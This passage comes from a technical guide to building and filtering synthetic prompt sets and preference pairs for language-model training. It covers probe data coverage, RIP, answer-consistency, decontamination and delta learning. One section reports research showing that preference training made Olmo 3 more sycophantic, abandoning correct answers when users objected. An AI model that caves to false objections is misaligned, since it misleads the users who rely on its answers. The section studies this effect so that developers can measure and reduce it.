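More wordings of the same tasks will not make up for a missing kind of task. Checkervarty (2026) measured how much such gaps matter in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, for example to flag a dangerous conversation. Checkervarty trained probes to recognise high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instruction.

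Four generators wrote the training conversations from either a general description of the concept or a detailed one that also listed the kinds of conversation the probe would be applied to. The scores below are averages over the four generators; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| What the probe detects | General description, 590 examples | Detailed description, 80 examples | Detailed description, 590 examples |
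|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Harmful replies | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Following instructions | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

For following instructions, 80 examples from the detailed description were as useful as 590 from the general one. For harmful replies, the detailed description added almost nothing. How much it helps depends on whether examples of one kind of conversation help with the others. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation scored 0.98 on the other kinds, compared with 0.80 for following instructions. A refusal and a reply that contradicts its source both fail to follow instructions, but they have little else in common.

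Checkervarty turns this into a rough rule for the size of a dataset. If there are $K$ kinds of conversation and a probe trained on one kind scores $T$ on the others, then the number of mixed examples worth one example of the right kind is about

$$R=1+2(K-1)(1-T)$$

With six kinds and $T=0.80$, the rule gives $R=3$. The measured value for following instructions was about 5, and in most cases the rule was within a factor of two of the measurement.

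Pooling data from several generators gave mixed results here too. It helped the high-stakes probes, made no difference to the harmful-reply probes and hurt the instruction probes.

A probe is much simpler than a language model, so these dataset sizes won't apply to instruction tuning. Checkervarty also wrote the detailed descriptions knowing how the test sets were built, and a developer who has to guess what users will ask would probably gain less from them. But the same check should work for prompts. A developer can train a small model on each category in turn and test it on the others, then add more prompts to the categories that don't improve with training on other categories.

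### Training repeatedly on model output

The risk of losing variety grows when a model trains on its own output and then generates the next round of data. Fithian and colleagues cite two 2024 results on this risk. Shumailov and colleagues found that repeated training of this kind can cause model collapse, in which rare output disappears. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the outcome depends on whether the synthetic data replaces the earlier data or accumulates alongside it. The results are compatible because collapse is mainly a danger when the original data is replaced.

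Chance alone can remove a rare task. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is about repairing clocks, and a generator trained on the set writes 1,000 new prompts in the same proportions. The chance that none of them is about clocks is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%. In that case, replacing the old prompts with the new ones removes the task permanently. Adding the new prompts to the old ones keeps the original clock prompt, so a later round can produce more.

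Accumulation gives less protection against a generator that favours typical output. In the earlier example, 40% of the original problems were about queues. Suppose the generator trains on the current data each round, sharpens its proportions with $\gamma=4$, and writes a batch as large as the original set. If each batch replaces the previous data, the share of queue problems falls to 16% after one round and 0.2% after two. If the batches accumulate instead, it falls to 28% and then 20%, so the decline is slower but doesn't stop.

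The dice problems in this example are all valid, so filtering out faulty problems wouldn't remove them. The developer would have to limit how many enter the pool, with quotas or by rejecting examples from crowded clusters. Prismatic Synthesis increased its pool more than tenfold in this way and still improved the trained model, although its developers never retrained the generator on the growing pool.

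## Filtering out bad prompts

Every generator produces some prompts that are broken, repeated or useless for training. Filters work best when run in order from least to most compute, because a prompt that a text search can reject should never reach a filter that needs 64 model answers.

### Text checks

The filters that need the least compute check only the characters in a prompt. They reject empty prompts, extreme lengths, phrases left over from the generator's instructions and text in the wrong language. *RMGAP* (2026), which describes a test for reward models, gives two examples. One rule removes role-play by discarding any prompt that contains "you are", "you're" or "imagine". The other selects English prompts by accepting only unaccented letters, Greek letters and scientific symbols.

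Both rules are crude. The first would discard "Why do your ears hurt when you are on a plane?" The second would discard an English question about a café because of the accent, yet accept the German question "Wie lange leben Goldfische?" Losing good prompts hardly matters when a developer needs a small, clean test set, but such rules can remove whole kinds of prompt from training data, so a sample of what each rule rejects is worth reading.

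### Duplicates

To find exact duplicates, RMGAP converts each prompt to lower case, strips spaces and punctuation, and compares the results. This catches copies that differ only by a comma. It would also treat "What is 1.5% of 80?" and "What is 15% of 80?" as the same prompt, so mathematics and code prompts need a version that strips less.

MinHash finds near-duplicates by shared wording. Let $A$ and $B$ be the sets of three-word runs in two prompts. Their overlap is

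$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Comparing every pair among 100,000 prompts would take about 5 billion comparisons. MinHash reduces this number by giving each prompt a short signature. A program hashes every three-word run in the prompt to a number and keeps the smallest, then repeats this with other hash functions until the signature has 100 numbers. Under each hash function, two prompts have the same smallest number with probability $J$, the fraction of their combined distinct three-word runs that appear in both. The share of the 100 numbers that match therefore estimates $J$. The program then compares only prompts whose signatures partly match.

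The goldfish poem and goldfish story share two of eight three-word runs, so $J$ is 0.25. A typical threshold of 0.8 keeps both, whereas the ROUGE-L filter dropped one. But if two 100-word problems differ by one number in the middle, $J$ is 0.94 and MinHash drops the second, even if the new number changes how the problem must be solved. MinHash also misses paraphrases.

Embeddings catch many paraphrases. RMGAP groups prompts with a similarity of at least 0.70 and keeps one from each group. The right threshold depends on the embedding model and the task, and the best way to set it is to read pairs just above and below a candidate value.

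### Answerability and judge ratings

A prompt can be unique and fluent but impossible to answer. A judge can check whether the prompt is missing information, whether its conditions conflict, and whether the target model has the tools it needs. These checks worked well for TaP, but a judge that only reads the prompt may miss contradictions that appear when someone tries to solve it, as with the five evenly spaced speakers.

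Incomplete prompts can still be useful. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) examined a coding dataset in which many of the worst-rated prompts had missing or contradictory information. The answers still contained working code because the models had made reasonable assumptions. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) proposes refining weak prompts instead of discarding them, which also helps keep rare categories in the dataset.

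Asking a judge for a general quality score is less useful. In four of the five datasets that Djuhera and colleagues studied, a judge rated over 75% of prompts "good" or "excellent", so the scores did little to separate them. Training results are also mixed. In *R.I.P*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) applied different filters to 20,000 real prompts from WildChat and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on the prompts each filter kept. Their judge, Llama 3.1 405B, rated each prompt five times. WildBench is a test made from difficult user requests.

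| Filter | Prompts kept | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 48.4% | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Judge, useful or not | 4,299 | 45.5% | 42.0 | 43.3 |
| Judge, score from 0 to 5 | 15,963 | 47.4% | 40.7 | 45.2 |
| Widest range of InsTag tags | 9,952 | 40.1% | 40.4 | 43.4 |
| RIP | 4,538 | 57.8% | 43.1 | 45.6 |

### Rejecting Instruction Preferences

RIP, short for Rejecting Instruction Preferences, judges a prompt by the answers it gets. The target model answers each prompt 64 times and a reward model scores the answers. The best and worst become a preference pair. RIP keeps the prompt only if it passes three tests:

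- The worst answer's reward is high enough.
- The worst answer is long enough.
- The gap between the best and worst rewards is small enough.

In the main experiment, each threshold was the median for the whole set.

The reasoning is that an unclear prompt makes the model guess, and some guesses go wrong. Suppose the model misreads a prompt in 5% of its answers. These misreadings barely change the average reward, but there is a 96% chance that at least one of 64 answers contains one, and that answer sets the minimum reward. With eight answers, the chance is only 34%. In line with this, filtering improved the trained model's reward on validation prompts by 0.0067 with 64 answers and 0.0039 with eight. A low minimum reward can also mean that the prompt is hard, or that the reward model scores a valid answer too low.

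RIP's lead is large on AlpacaEval 2. On the other two benchmarks, it beats the better of the two judge filters by about a point or less, which is within the margin of error on Arena-Hard. The length test doesn't seem to explain the gain, since the model trained with RIP gave slightly shorter answers on AlpacaEval 2 than the model trained without filtering.

The method also worked for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which scored 82.9 on Arena-Hard after training with filtering and 70.5 without it. When the 8-billion-parameter model supplied the answers used for filtering, the score was 76.7, so the smaller model gave half the improvement with less compute.

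Yu and colleagues generated 20,000 prompts in the style of Self-Instruct. Filtering them with RIP left 16,261 and raised the trained model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 49.1% to 58.3%. Using RIP to choose the seed prompts as well raised it to 60.2%. With those seeds, however, filtering the generated prompts lowered the Arena-Hard score from 43.7 to 42.1 and the WildBench score from 44.8 to 42.5, so a developer with good seeds may not need to filter again.

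There is little independent evidence. Djuhera and colleagues found almost no benefit from a "RIP-style" filter on Tülu 3's preference data, but they describe RIP as maximising the reward gap, when its rule does the opposite. Reward models also make mistakes as filters. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), two reward models agreed with human judgment on only 69% and 72% of the preference pairs they kept.

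### Agreement between answers

Developers can filter problems with one right answer by checking whether a model gives the same answer across several attempts. They usually take a majority vote, also called self-consistency, and drop a problem if no answer gets at least half the votes.

Yu and colleagues added a stricter test, called answer-consistency, to CoT-Self-Instruct. A model attempts the finished problem several times, given only the problem itself, and the filter keeps the problem only if the most common answer matches the one the generator recorded while writing it.

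In the coat-price example, the generator stored $80 and six of eight attempts gave $75. A majority vote would pass this problem because most attempts agree, and the developer would then have to replace the stored answer with $75 to avoid training on the mistake. Answer-consistency rejects the problem. It has the advantage of comparing answers based on different information, since the generator's answer comes from how it built the problem and the solver's comes only from the wording. The protection is weaker when one model does both jobs, as in these experiments, because it may make the same mistake twice.

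The next table shows the effect on the 5,000 reasoning problems described earlier, using the same four tests.

| Filter | Problems kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 53.0% |
| Majority vote | 4,034 | 55.1% |
| RIP | 2,419 | 56.2% |
| Answer-consistency | 2,926 | 57.2% |

All three filters helped even though they left less data. In a separate comparison with 893 problems per set, problems filtered by answer-consistency led to a score of 54.2%, compared with 50.9% for unfiltered problems. The small filtered set also did better than all 5,000 unfiltered problems. Majority vote and RIP both led to scores of about 53% at this size, so it is unclear which of the two is better. Generating problems until 10,000 had passed the answer-consistency filter raised the score to 58.7%.

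The filter depends on good stored answers. When the generator wrote problems and answers without reasoning, only 646 of 5,000 passed, and the score rose only from 42.7% to 45.1%. Filtering can also hurt when the solver is weak. In one test where the base model supplied the reference answers, a majority vote kept 1,757 of 5,000 problems written without reasoning and lowered the score from 42.2% to 41.5%.

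Both agreement filters discard hard but valid problems. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time and its wrong answers vary, the right answer gets at least half the votes in only about 7% of sets of 16 attempts. Answer-consistency can keep such a problem, since the right answer only has to be the most common one. It fails when most attempts make the same mistake. If the stored coat price were correctly $75 but most attempts gave $80, answer-consistency would reject the problem, and a majority vote would keep it with the wrong answer. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that rejected problems may be mislabelled or simply too difficult. A stronger solver can recover some of them.

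### How filters change the category mix

A single reward threshold for all topics keeps more prompts from the topics that the reward model scores highly. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, training on pairs of answers to the same prompt doesn't determine how scores compare across prompts. Suppose the worst answer to an advice prompt scores 0.14 on average and the worst answer to a coding prompt scores 0.11, both with a standard deviation of 0.02. A threshold of 0.126 would then keep 76% of the advice prompts and 21% of the coding prompts, so an even split would become 78% advice.

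Yu and colleagues noticed a shift of this kind and stopped using one threshold for chat prompts. Instead, they generated 32 prompts from each pair of seeds and kept the one whose worst answer scored highest, so each pair contributed equally. This preserves the mix but requires 160,000 candidates for 5,000 prompts, and keeps one prompt from every group even if all 32 are poor. The average chat score rose only from 53.9% to 54.7%, and the Arena-Hard scores fell slightly. Filtering human prompts with RIP raised the average more, from 46.8% to 50.7%, probably because those prompts contained more noise.

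RIP can also delete safety prompts. In the WildChat experiment, the share of prompts that GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 405B refused at least once fell from 12.3% to zero, because refusals tend to be short and get low rewards. This is welcome in a dataset meant only for general chat, but it would remove the prompts a developer needs to teach refusals, so safety prompts should bypass the filter in that case.

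Djuhera and colleagues show how much such losses can matter. They merged five preference datasets, then kept only pairs where the prompt was rated well and a reward model also preferred the chosen answer. Information-seeking prompts made up 28.5% of the result, compared with 48.6% of Tülu 3's data, the largest source. Reasoning prompts made up 5.8%, compared with 19.0%. Merging the datasets caused some of this difference, and its exact size is doubtful because the paper elsewhere gives Tülu 3's information-seeking share as 38%.

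They then put back 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, as well as 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs for which they relaxed the prompt-quality rule. Llama 3.1 8B's average over 14 tests rose from 54.2% to 56.0%, and the final 3,000 pairs contributed 0.7 points of that gain. The strict filter had evidently rejected useful prompts. Comparing the category mix before and after each filter would reveal such losses before training.

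### Test questions in the training data

Decontamination is meant to keep test scores meaningful, not to improve the model. If a training prompt repeats a test question, the model can score well without having learned the general skill.

The standard way to detect prompts that overlap with test questions is to search for shared runs of words or characters. GPT-3's developers used runs of 13 words, and GPT-4's used runs of 50 characters. This method misses most paraphrases and translations. It also produces false positives. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports documents that share text with a test question but are unrelated to it.

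Paraphrases are the larger problem for synthetic prompts. Suppose a test includes a question about how many apples Tom has left after he gives his sister a third of his 12 apples. A generator might write, "A baker with a dozen rolls sells one in three. How many remain?" The calculation is the same, but the two questions share no long run of words that a filter could match.

*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) found contamination in CodeAlpaca, a set of coding tasks written by a GPT model. The developers of phi-1, a Microsoft coding model, also found subtle contamination in model-written data. A generator may have memorised test questions during training, or may rewrite one from its seeds. Developers should therefore decontaminate both the seeds and the finished prompts.

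A search by meaning uses embeddings to find the training prompts closest to each test question, and a judge then decides whether solving one would be enough to solve the other. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) applied this search to all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. They found matches for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces test of competition programming and for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python. No standard method removed more than 6.5% of the matching pairs, and MinHash removed almost none.

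The judge is necessary because similar prompts often pose different tasks. Even among pairs with a similarity above 0.8, only 60% to 85% were true matches. However, the judge missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training text covered only part of the test problem.

Even a little contamination can distort scores. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training items match a test question in meaning. When rewritten questions from MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, made up that share of the training data, scores on MuSR's other questions rose by 10 to 11 points. The gains mostly didn't carry over to related tests, although Olmo 3 scored near chance on the one the researchers compared with MuSR.

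However, removing every match would remove too much useful data. The definition includes training problems that are more general than the test question, and one of the MBPP matches is ordinary code for flattening a nested list, which a Python model should learn to write. For such basic skills, writing a new test is better than deleting the training data.

Simple checks still matter. Spiesberger and colleagues found that at least 49.5% of the test set for ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark, appeared word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

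### From 100,000 raw prompts to a finished set

The table below follows 100,000 synthetic reasoning problems through the filters. All the costs are illustrative. The sourced rates come from different kinds of prompt, so a developer would need to replace those rates with ones from a trial run.

| Step | Share kept | Basis for the rate | Prompts left | Cost of step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | | | 100,000 | $100 |
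| Format and language | 95% | Illustrative | 95,000 | About $0 |
| Exact and near-duplicates | 80% | Illustrative | 76,000 | $1 |
| Answerability | 96.5% | Sourced: valid problems in Persona Hub's sample of 200 | 73,340 | $76 |
| Judge rating, five opinions | 80% | Sourced: Yu and colleagues, on real chat prompts | 58,672 | $367 |
| Answer-consistency | 58.5% | Sourced: Yu and colleagues, on 5,000 reasoning problems | 34,323 | $1,173 |
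| Decontamination by meaning | 99.96% | Sourced: Spiesberger and colleagues, on Olmo 3's data | 34,309 | $172 |

The total cost is about $1,890, or 5.5 cents per kept prompt. Writing each raw prompt costs a tenth of a cent. The repeated attempts used to check answer consistency account for 62% of the total. Running them first would raise the total to about $2,530, or 7.4 cents per kept prompt, for the same number of prompts, assuming each filter still kept the same share.

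Chat prompts would need RIP instead of answer-consistency. RIP accepted 23% of WildChat prompts and 81% of prompts in the style of Self-Instruct, so about 13,000 to 48,000 prompts could remain after that step. With either filter, the developer should save the model's answers, because they also show how difficult each prompt is for that model.

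## Choosing prompts for preference pairs

A prompt that works well for instruction tuning can be useless for preference training. A teacher can write a correct answer to "What is the capital of France?" for the target model to imitate, but a competent model that answers it twice will say Paris both times, so the preference label reflects only incidental differences in wording. Random effects of wording on the labels mostly cancel out over many pairs, but the model learns consistent biases, such as a judge's preference for longer answers.

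Preference training therefore needs prompts whose answers differ in quality. This difference depends on both the prompt and the models that answer it.

### Preference variance

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, propose a way to measure how much a prompt's answers differ. Let $p_\theta(x;y_i,y_j)=\sigma(\beta[\Delta(y_i)-\Delta(y_j)])$ be the probability, according to the target model's own implicit scores, that $y_i$ is a better answer to prompt $x$ than $y_j$. The preference variance, or PVar, is the variance of this probability over pairs of answers that the target model writes:

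$$\text{PVar}_\theta[x]=\operatorname{Var}_{y_i,y_j\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[p_\theta(x;y_i,y_j)\big]$$

The implicit scores change during training, so in practice Guo and colleagues use scores $r_i$ from a separate reward model. Each pair counts in both orders, which makes the average probability exactly one half. With $n$ answers, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{PVar}}[x]=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\Big(\sigma(r_i-r_j)-\tfrac12\Big)^2$$

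The estimate is zero when all the answers score the same, and it can't exceed 0.25. Suppose a reward model scores five answers to each of three prompts:

| Prompt | Scores | Gap between best and worst | PVar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France | 3.0, 3.1, 3.1, 3.2, 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| A letter to a landlord | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 0.129 |
| A poem about a goldfish | −3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 6 | 0.099 |

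Two letters that score one point apart have a preference probability of $\sigma(1)=0.73$ and contribute $(0.73-0.5)^2$, or about 0.05. The best and worst letters have a probability of 0.98 and contribute 0.23. Averaging over all ten pairs gives a PVar of 0.129. The poems have the largest gap but a lower PVar than the letters, because six of their ten pairs are ties, which contribute zero. A single very low score may be the reward model's mistake, and it affects PVar less than it affects the gap.

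Guo and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the size of the DPO gradient for a prompt:

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x)\rVert\le C(x,\theta)\;\text{PVar}_\theta[x]^{1/3}$$

The factor $C$ grows with $\beta$, the maximum answer length and the sensitivity of the model's output to its weights. The proof separates pairs with probabilities near one half, which contribute little, from the rest, which are rare when PVar is low. The limit scales with the cube root of PVar, so a PVar 1,000 times smaller lowers it only tenfold. A high PVar allows a large update but doesn't guarantee one.

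As stated, the bound can't hold for labelled pairs at the start of training. The target and reference models are identical at that point, so every $p_\theta$ is one half and PVar is zero. The bound then implies that the gradient is zero, but the gradient for the first DPO update on a labelled pair is nonzero. A second version of the bound uses the reward-model estimate, but it adds error terms that can be much larger than PVar.

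A simpler argument supports the idea better. If a labeller prefers $y_i$ to $y_j$ with probability $q$, the expected gradient at the start of training is proportional to $q-\frac12$. When labels follow the reward model's probabilities, the estimated PVar is the average of $(q-\frac12)^2$. Training on a prompt with a PVar near zero therefore moves the model in almost no consistent direction.

Choosing prompts by PVar gave modest gains. Guo and colleagues trained two models on each of two prompt sets, using the half with the highest PVar, the half with the lowest or a random half. The top half beat the random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length. Even the bottom half of the UltraFeedback prompts raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 24.8% to 34.8%. Choosing by PVar also beat choosing by the largest reward gap in all six comparisons.

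With UltraFeedback's original labels, training on only the 10% of prompts with the highest PVar gave 34.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and 30.3% on Arena-Hard, compared with 32.5% and 28.8% for the full set. The full-set model was behind even at its best checkpoint. The labels came from GPT-4, although Guo and colleagues call them human. More importantly, the study didn't include a random 10% for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from PVar and how much from training on less data.

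PVar selection also partly conflicts with RIP, which drops prompts with a large gap between the best and worst answers. RIP would probably reject the goldfish prompt in the table because of its one bad poem, while PVar would rank it fairly high. RIP may work better for noisy prompts, because a very bad answer is then more likely to come from an unclear prompt.

### Where the two answers come from

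UltraFeedback, from 2023, is the best-known early example of pairing answers from several models. A pool of models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 rated the answers. The models differed greatly in ability, so the answers to most prompts differed in quality.

That contrast can disappear as the models in the pool improve. *Olmo 3* (2025), the paper on the open model of that name, describes trying to modernise the UltraFeedback method with better answering models and a better judge, GPT-4.1. The new data gave an average score of 55.4 over nine tests, no better than the 55.5 from the previous generation's data. The developers suspected that all the answers had become too good to differ much. Always including answers from weak models raised the average to 56.3, and using the worst answer as the rejected one raised it to 57.4.

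Another approach is to sample both answers from the target model. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, describe how they did this for a family of Japanese models:

1. The target model answers each prompt four times.
2. A judge, gpt-oss-120b, scores each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 10.
3. The best and worst answers become the pair.
4. A filter keeps the pair only if the best answer scores above 6, the scores differ by at least 2, and the longer answer has no more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the shorter.

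Safety prompts had their own five-point scale and looser limits. Nearly all the prompts came from the instruction-tuning data. Each model had its own set, with about 155,000 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 144,000 for the larger one.

The pair counts show how much a prompt's usefulness depends on the model's current ability. The models can reason at low, medium or high effort before answering. For the smaller model, one set of mathematics prompts yielded 5,000 pairs at low effort, 5,000 at medium and only 874 at high. This is probably because the model solved most problems in all four attempts when it reasoned more, although the length rule may also have removed some pairs.

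Olmo 3 uses delta learning, which Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025, to build preference pairs from the answers of a large and a small model. In these pairs, the large model's answer is always the chosen one. The idea is that a model can learn from the difference between the two answers even when the chosen answer is no better than the one it would give itself.

An experiment in *Olmo 3* supports this. Training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to imitate answers from Qwen3 32B lowered its average score on ten tests from 70.3 to 64.5. Training the original model to prefer such answers over ones from Qwen3 0.6B raised its average to 72.9.

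With such unequal models, almost any prompt produces two different answers, but the difference may be in style rather than quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a simple formula for this. If the stronger model uses a feature such as bullet points in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the weaker model in a share $p_r$, someone who looks only at that feature can identify the chosen answer with accuracy

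$$\text{Acc}=\frac12+\frac12\,\lvert p_c-p_r\rvert$$

With shares of 70% and 30%, the accuracy is 70%. More data from the same two models doesn't reduce it. The accuracy can be higher within one kind of task than over the whole set, because the stronger model may use bullet points more in one kind of task and less in another.

Length was an easy clue in some of the preference pairs Curci and colleagues tested. Qwen3-4B's answer was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's 82% of the time. In a set that a judge labelled, the chosen answer was longer 55% of the time. On school mathematics problems, a simple classifier that used only formatting, not length, perfectly separated the answers of one pair of models.

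Curci and colleagues then trained models on the same prompts with different answers. The judged set raised a small Olmo 2 model's average over four tests by 4.8 points, while sets with answers from a single pair of models lowered it by 0.1 on average. Sets with answers from nine models, still without a judge, were better than single-pair sets for three of four other target models but remained well behind the judged data.

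The Olmo 3 developers had more success with delta learning. It gave an average of 57.6 on their nine tests, about the same as their best judged pairs. Combining the two kinds of pair gave 60.4. The disagreement may come from differences in the target models or in the quality of the judged data. In either case, relying on one pair of models for the whole set looks risky.

Prompt wording can slightly reduce differences in length and formatting. A request for "one plain sentence" leaves less room for them than an open question does, provided both models follow it.

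### Olmo 3's prompt mix

The Olmo 3 developers also tested which prompts to use. Their baseline was a nearly uniform random sample of 100,000 prompts from a pool made up mostly of instruction-tuning prompts. The main exception was WildChat, which they limited to 35% of the mix, explaining in a footnote, "If you read Wildchat prompts for a month, you would too."

They then removed one category at a time, and separately combined 50,000 baseline prompts with 50,000 from a single category. Adding prompts from a category did not reliably improve the matching skill. Adding coding prompts, for example, lowered scores on coding tests. The developers' explanation is that the number of prompts in a category doesn't determine how much the paired answers differ.

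Results from another dataset support this explanation. Djuhera and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Code-Preference-Pairs, which contains only coding prompts, and the model's score on the coding test HumanEval rose from 57.9% to 70.7%. The rejected answers in that set often have obvious faults, such as syntax errors or missing features. Coding prompts can evidently help a great deal when the pairs show what makes code wrong. But the same training lowered the model's score on a science test from 55.0% to 45.1%, so using only one category of prompt can make a model worse at other tasks.

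The developers finally wrote nine candidate mixes by hand, guided by these experiments, and found that the hand-made mixes beat random sampling. The final preference mix for the non-reasoning model differs considerably from its instruction-tuning mix:

| Kind of prompt | Share of 2.15 million instruction-tuning prompts | Share of 260,000 preference prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Chat and exact instructions | 21% | 28% |
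| Coding | 15% | 16% |
| Mathematics | 13% | 10% |
| Science | 5% | 13% |
| Safety | 5% | 10% |
| Logic puzzles and other checkable reasoning | 22% | 0% |
| Tool use | 11% | 0% |
| Everything else | 9% | 22% |

The last row includes 10,000 synthetic conversations of the kind TurnWise studied and 22,000 UltraFeedback prompts that the model had not seen in instruction tuning.

More pairs did not always help either. Scores on AlpacaEval and a logic puzzle test rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 delta-learning pairs, then levelled off or fell. Scores on a 2024 mathematics competition were still rising at that point. The developers therefore tuned the number of pairs along with the learning rate. A developer who compares two prompt mixes at only one dataset size could easily choose the worse mix.

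The two answers in a pair can also differ too much in length. In a fifth of the delta-learning pairs, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. For chat and conversations, the developers kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This lowered some mathematics scores at first, but the model did better after later reinforcement learning.

### Reused prompts and doubtful labels

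Developers can make more preference pairs by sampling more answers to the prompts they already have. In experiments reported in *Tulu 3* (2024), this added little to the results of preference training, while using more unique prompts improved them.

Another common kind of reuse is to take prompts from the instruction-tuning set. An early Tülu 3 preference mix included such prompts alongside others, and LLM-jp-4 relied on them almost entirely. This avoids the work of writing new prompts, but the model has already learned a good answer to each one, so its samples may differ less from each other than they would on a new prompt. Measuring the spread of scores on a few hundred reused prompts and a few hundred new ones would show whether this matters for a particular model.

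Even when the answers differ, the label may be wrong. In their November 2025 audit of five open preference datasets, Djuhera and colleagues used a reward model to check which answer was better. Its choice matched the label on only 70% to 80% of pairs in Tülu 3's set, UltraFeedback and two others. Some of the mismatches are probably the reward model's own errors, and others come from nearly identical answers. The labels in Code-Preference-Pairs matched more often, perhaps because faults in code are easier to spot.

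The contrast is weak in HelpSteer, where the score differences between chosen and rejected answers cluster around zero. Training on HelpSteer raised Llama 3.1 8B's average over 14 tests by only 0.4 points, compared with 3.9 for Tülu 3's set, which is also far larger. UltraMix, which Djuhera and colleagues selected from the five datasets, is 30% smaller than Tülu 3's set and beat it on all eight models they trained, by 1.1 to 2.5 points.

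The audit also found that chosen answers to well-written prompts received higher rewards, which Djuhera and colleagues take as evidence that poor prompts weaken preference training. But reward scores are hard to compare across prompts, and a high score for the chosen answer doesn't show that the rejected one is worse.

### How sycophancy spreads through neutral prompts

Preference pairs can have varied prompts, clear contrasts and correct labels and still teach a model something unwanted. Blank, Ying and colleagues traced a rise in sycophancy in Olmo 3 to preference pairs that had almost nothing to do with sycophancy (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, August 2026).

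Blank and colleagues' test starts with a multiple-choice question that the model answers correctly. The user then objects, for example with "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The sycophancy rate is how often the model switches to a wrong answer. They used 1,000 questions that every model in the study could answer, with 11 objections to each.

Olmo 3's preference data has about 125,000 delta-learning pairs, 125,000 judged pairs and 10,000 conversations, so the researchers could train the 7-billion-parameter model separately on the delta-learning pairs and on the judged pairs.

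| Preference training | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| None (after instruction tuning) | 12% |
| Full preference set | 32% |
| Judged pairs only | Below 22% |
| Delta-learning pairs only | 35% |
| Delta-learning pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |

The source seems to be the two models that wrote the delta-learning answers. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen answers, was 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. The answers in the judged pairs came from 23 models, so the average difference in sycophancy between their chosen and rejected answers was probably smaller.

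To test this explanation, Blank and colleagues kept the delta-learning prompts and trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of teacher models. The log ratio $\ln(s_C/s_R)$ accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the sycophancy rates of the teachers that wrote the chosen and rejected answers. Larger teachers also tended to be more sycophantic, so part of this relationship could reflect some other difference between large and small models.

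The pairs themselves showed little sign of the problem. Only 4% involved more than one user turn, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 examples. The model didn't give in to a false objection in any of those. Chosen answers agreed with the user slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% versus 6.4% of the time). When only one of the two answers accepted a user's false premise, that answer was the chosen one in just 10.6% of cases.

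Filtering also made little difference. Blank and colleagues removed the 60,000 pairs most strongly linked to sycophancy, which they identified by comparing the model's internal activations on each pair with the change that training produced. The same method had, however, worked against a different unwanted behaviour. About 75,000 randomly chosen delta-learning pairs were enough to produce the full effect, which suggests that the signal is spread thinly over the whole set.

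The comparison with Tülu 3 is the clearest evidence that the prompts had little to do with the increase in sycophancy. Preference training on Tülu 3's original judged pairs slightly reduced sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones by Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, sycophancy more than doubled. Reviewing the prompts could not have predicted this difference, because they were the same in both cases.

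Prompt design can therefore determine which tasks a model practises and how much the answers to them differ in quality, but it can't ensure that the model learns only from the difference in quality. The evidence so far covers one kind of sycophancy in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Blank and colleagues recommend using models with similar sycophancy rates for the chosen and rejected answers, which could mean having a judge choose from a large pool. Developers who want the gains from delta learning can at least measure honesty, refusals and sycophancy in both answering models first, because a large difference in any of these could pass to the target model. Adding prompts in which users are sometimes right and sometimes wrong might counteract the effect, but the study didn't test that.

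## Testing whether a prompt set is any good

Some faults appear only after training, as Olmo 3's sycophancy did, so the final test of a prompt set is to train a model on it. Quicker checks come first, because a wasted training run uses far more resources than an afternoon of reading prompts.

### Checks before training

A developer should read a random sample of prompts from each category, because a sample of 50 from the whole set would include only about two from a category that makes up 4% of it. Even if 50 prompts from one category all look sound, as many as 6% of the prompts in that category could be faulty. Trying to answer some of the prompts also helps.

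Next, the developer can shuffle 50 generated prompts with 50 real ones from the same category and ask people to sort them into real and generated. If people do much better than chance, the reasons they give (for example, every generated prompt opens with a greeting, or none contains a typo) show what to fix.

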